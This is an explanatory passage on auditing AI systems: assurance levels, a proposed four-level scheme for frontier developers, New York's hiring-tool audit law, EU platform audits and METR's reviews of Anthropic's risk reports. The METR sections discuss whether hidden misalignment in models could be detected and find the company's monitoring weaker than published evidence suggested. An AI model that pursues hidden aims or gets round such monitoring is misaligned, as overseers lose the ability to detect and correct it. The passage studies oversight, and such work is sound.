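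For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work, mostly asking questions and looking for figures that seem odd. The conclusion is worded so indirectly that an auditor who looked at very little could honestly write it: "Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the vendor failed to test its releases."

Suppose the vendor released 20 versions last year and skipped testing on four of them. An auditor giving limited assurance might ask the head of testing whether the vendor had tested every version, and read her summary. An auditor giving reasonable assurance would pick versions at random, find the original test files, check the dates and rerun some of the tests. The second auditor is far more likely to find the untested versions.

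The assurance level in an audit report describes how much evidence the auditor has, not how well the company did. For example, an auditor can have high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

### Positive, negative and withheld opinions

An auditor who has finished the work can give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with reservations (which accountants call "qualified"), or a negative opinion (which they call "adverse"). For the CV tool, these might mean that the vendor tested all 20 releases, tested all 20 but kept poor records for two, or skipped four.

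The auditor can also withhold an opinion, which accountants call a disclaimer. How a buyer should respond depends on the reason, though readers tend to treat all disclaimers as neutral. If only 41 applicants were over 60, nobody is at fault and the buyer should ask for more data. If the vendor refused to hand over its test files, the buyer should consider that they may contain unfavorable results. Brundage and colleagues think that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as accounting standards already allow. Otherwise a company that expects a negative opinion can get a milder result by refusing access.

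### Four levels for frontier developers

Two levels of assurance seem too few for frontier developers, because outsiders may worry about anything from a careless test to a secret training run. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels", which differ in what auditors can detect.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What auditors should be able to detect | What they could still miss |
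|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures of safeguards, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
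| 3, high | Several years, possibly several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting, undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, collusion, tampered hardware |
| 4, very high | Continuous, possibly several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

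At level 1, the auditors test one system from outside and accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. A typical conclusion would be that after three weeks they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Accountants call this limited assurance, and its weakness is that the auditors may have missed evidence that a more thorough audit would find.

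At level 2, the auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests, interview staff from several departments and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They could then confirm that the company followed its own rule for deciding whether to release the model. But they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, and that the areas they didn't look at resemble the ones they did.

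Level 3 gives auditors the authority to examine any system or decision for years, and someone other than the company has to pay them. Level 4 adds surprise inspections, hardware checks, rewards for whistleblowers and several audit teams that don't depend on one another. Brundage and colleagues, who have arms control in mind, think such audits might one day be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

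The column on what auditors could miss is the most useful part of the scheme. A customer can learn a lot from a level 2 report if they think the company is honest but overstretched, but much less if they think it is lying. Even at level 3, a very sceptical reader would not rely on the result if the stakes were very high.

The scheme itself calls for caution because it rests on estimates. Its lists of what auditors can detect are expectations, not results from trials in which audit teams searched for planted faults. Its costs are also guesses, which Brundage and colleagues make "with very high uncertainty". If the guesses are roughly right, a level 1 audit would cost a company with $500 million in revenue about 0.1% of a year's revenue, so cost is a poor excuse for the largest developers to skip one.

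They expected level 2 to become practical by mid-2026, and thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

### New York City's hiring law

A well-written report achieves little if nobody publishes or checks it. New York City has had this problem with Local Law 144, which the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced since 5 July 2023.

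Under the law, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

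The law does not set a pass mark or require the auditor to give an opinion. Under this law, an employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 can post that figure and keep using the tool, though rejected applicants could use the figure in a discrimination case. The auditor doesn't have to examine age or disability.

#### Few employers posted an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (under 5%) and notices to candidates from 13.

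The students could not tell whether the other 373 employers were breaking the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An employer that decides its recruiters make the real choice can post nothing. The "null compliance" of the title means that an applicant who finds nothing posted cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has one that the law doesn't cover, or is ignoring the law.

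The rule also gives employers with bad results a reason not to publish them. If an audit shows a ratio of 0.6, the employer's lawyer may suggest reconsidering whether the law applies, because posting the result would give evidence to anyone who wants to sue. The audits that do appear are therefore probably better than average, and readers should not treat them as a fair sample of the tools in use. Only 116 are known to have been public at any time between July 2023 and early November 2024.

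#### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible cases.

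Some of the 17 may be lawful, since the Comptroller called them only potential violations. But even if half were lawful, the department would have missed most of the rest. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's reviews and its handling of complaints. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline to ask about hiring tools, three-quarters of their calls never reached the department.

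Relying on complaints was a weak plan from the start, because an employer that posts no notice keeps applicants from learning they have grounds to complain. The department could have searched for missing audits itself, as the students did, but it would have had to ask employers what software they use.

The penalty for a single violation is small, up to $500 for the first and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use is a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days could owe up to $44,000. That might worry a small company, but only if it expected to be checked. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city promised to improve.

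Defenders of the law can say that before 2023 almost no employer published selection rates for its hiring software, and a few now do. The city could fix much of what went wrong without abandoning audits. It could require every large employer to state publicly whether it uses a covered tool and, if it thinks it doesn't, to explain why. Inspectors could then find false statements.

### Yearly audits of online platforms in the EU

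The EU's Digital Services Act avoids the main loophole in New York's law because platforms do not decide whether the Act applies to them. The European Commission designates services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Article 37 requires each one to commission an audit every year.

The auditor has to reach one of three conclusions, with reasonable assurance, on each of the platform's obligations: positive, positive with comments, or negative. Some obligations are easy to check, such as having a contact point for users. The obligation to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks to society is much harder to check, and two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether a platform has met it.

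The auditor then combines the conclusions into an overall opinion, which is negative if even one of them is negative. A platform that published one report late could therefore get the same overall opinion as one that ignored the risks to children. To judge how serious the failures are, readers have to go through the obligations one by one and give more weight to those that protect people than to those about paperwork.

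The first reports came out in late November 2024. Large accounting firms did most of the audits. EY audited the services of Google and Meta, and KPMG audited TikTok. Other auditors included FTI Consulting, which audited X, and Holistic AI, a specialist in AI audits, which audited Wikipedia.

Some auditors declined to reach conclusions about obligations that the Commission was already investigating. This is understandable, because a legal ruling could supersede a private firm's opinion within months, or one side in the dispute could quote it. But as a result, readers learn least about the matters where the regulator has the strongest suspicions.

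It also makes it hard to tell whether auditors and the Commission agree. Where the auditor withheld a conclusion, there is nothing to compare. Where both reached a conclusion, they may have looked at different months, and the Commission can reject the standard that an auditor used to assess a vague duty. The Commission isn't bound by an audit opinion, because it can demand documents and inspect a platform itself.

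The Commission can fine companies, which auditors cannot, but it works more slowly. It opened its case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025, the Commission's first fine under the Act. An auditor had time for two rounds of reports in those two years. The Commission found that X's blue checkmarks misled users about whose accounts had been verified, that its advertising database was not transparent enough, and that it obstructed researchers who wanted public data.

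The Act's best feature may be that platforms must respond to their audits. When an auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the report must include recommendations, and the platform has one month to set out in writing how it will carry them out. If it rejects a recommendation, it must explain why and say what it will do instead. The platform must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report, though it may remove confidential information from the published versions. Journalists can then use the next year's audit to check whether the platform did what it promised.

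### METR's reviews of Anthropic

No law required Anthropic to have its safety claims reviewed, so the company and the reviewer had to agree on the terms. The results show that a reader can learn a lot from the reasons behind a conclusion, even a favourable one.

Anthropic publishes reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. METR reviewed one part of the February 2026 report, on the risk from AI that automates research. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but called the evidence in the report "inadequate". Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests.

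METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response to its review, and published both the original review and an updated one. This was a good decision, because readers who saw only the updated review would have learned of fewer faults and not known what the report looked like before METR reviewed it.

#### The October review

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) addressed misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models probably don't have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of any remaining harm. It rated the overall risk as low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the February rating was "very low".

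METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), published their assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

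METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk is low, but METR's reasons are more important than the rating, because they suggest that it could soon stop being valid. If a model is safe because its safeguards work, the next model may be safe too, but if it is safe because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, the conclusion gets weaker with each more capable model.

Going through the review with the six questions in mind turns up other limits:

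- **Object.** The review covered the section on misalignment. The Next Web's headline refers to something else in Anthropic's report, which disclosed that contractors had used its models for eleven months with the filters against bioweapons switched off. METR's agreement about misalignment is no comfort on that.
- **Access.** The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described their work as "relatively lightweight".
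- **Control of the text.** Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments.
- **Withheld material.** The internal version contained examples that the public version left out. They led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Readers have to take METR's word on the last point because they can't see the unpublished examples behind it. It's still a strong argument for outside review, because without METR the public would have judged the monitoring by the published examples and overrated it.

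Anthropic deserves some credit for letting such a critical review appear. But a company's power to block reviews can still affect what reaches the public, because readers never see the ones it blocks.

#### More access, more redactions

Under new terms introduced in October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company computers and a place to work, according to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026). Anthropic gave up the right to veto publication of their risk analysis but could still redact non-public information.

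On 5 November METR published two documents based on this deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. However, METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating research.

The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were quite uncertain how to interpret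 much of the redacted evidence.

The October review had little access and no redactions, while the November assessment had a great deal of access and many redactions. This trade-off will probably be common, because an auditor who sees more will also see more that the company wants to keep secret. The deeper review is still more useful, provided that the auditor may say what kind of material is missing and whether its conclusions depend on it, as METR was allowed to do. If an auditor left out such material without disclosing the omission, the report would be much harder to use.

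### What made the reports matter

| | New York's hiring law | EU platform audits | METR's reviews of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | A summary, if the employer decides that the law applies | The report and the platform's reply, without confidential parts | The review, sometimes heavily redacted |
| Duty to answer criticism | None | A written reply within a month | None in law |
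| Possible penalty | Up to $1,500 per violation for using an unaudited tool or giving no notice | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking the Act | None |

An audit report has to be published before outsiders can act on it. Students could count missing audits in New York only because the law required employers to post their audits. From 2028, an Illinois law will also require frontier developers to publish redacted audit reports.

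Publishing an audit does not by itself make anyone fix a problem. New York employers can post a bad impact ratio and do nothing about it. A duty to reply to audit findings is easy to add, and a company that has answered a letter about a fault would struggle to claim later that it didn't know about it.

Regulators also need to be able to check a report's claims. Under Article 77 of the EU's AI Act, an equality body can request documents and, if these don't settle whether someone's rights were violated, ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. An equality body that distrusts a vendor's claims about its CV tool could therefore get the tool tested without the vendor's consent. It would still need staff who can understand the documents. Without them, it could miss problems, as the city did when it looked at the same 32 companies as the Comptroller and missed most of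 the problems the Comptroller found.

A certificate should also be revocable. Under the AI Act, if a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. The provider can appeal. These actions only help buyers who hear about them, so an employer should look up a certificate again before renewing a contract rather than rely on the copy it filed two years earlier.

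#### When to audit again

A review once or twice a year, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for a company's governance, is too rare for software that changes every few weeks. For the CV tool, a sensible list of events that should trigger an extra review would be:

- a new version of the model, or a new source of training data
- a change in the cut-off score, or in what recruiters see on their screens
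- use for a new kind of job, or in a new country or language
- a selection rate for any group that falls well below the rate in the last audit
- a court ruling, or several complaints that describe the same fault.

Not all of these require a full audit. Repeating the old tests may be enough after a new version, but deploying the system in a new country raises legal questions that auditors can't answer by repeating tests.

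Incidents are harder to track, because someone has to report them. Once the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, providers will have to tell the authorities about serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them. The definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool should count. But a provider may not learn that its tool discriminated until a court or an auditor finds that it did, which could take years.

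Employers can arrange most of this in their contract for the CV tool, without waiting for lawmakers. The contract can require the vendor to hand over the full audit report, answer every criticism within a month, announce changes before making them, and pay for a new audit after any event on the list. It can also let the employer stop using the tool without penalty if the auditor withdraws a conclusion. A small employer may not have the bargaining power to get all of these terms, but a city government or a large retailer probably does. If the vendor changes its practice for them, its smaller customers benefit too.
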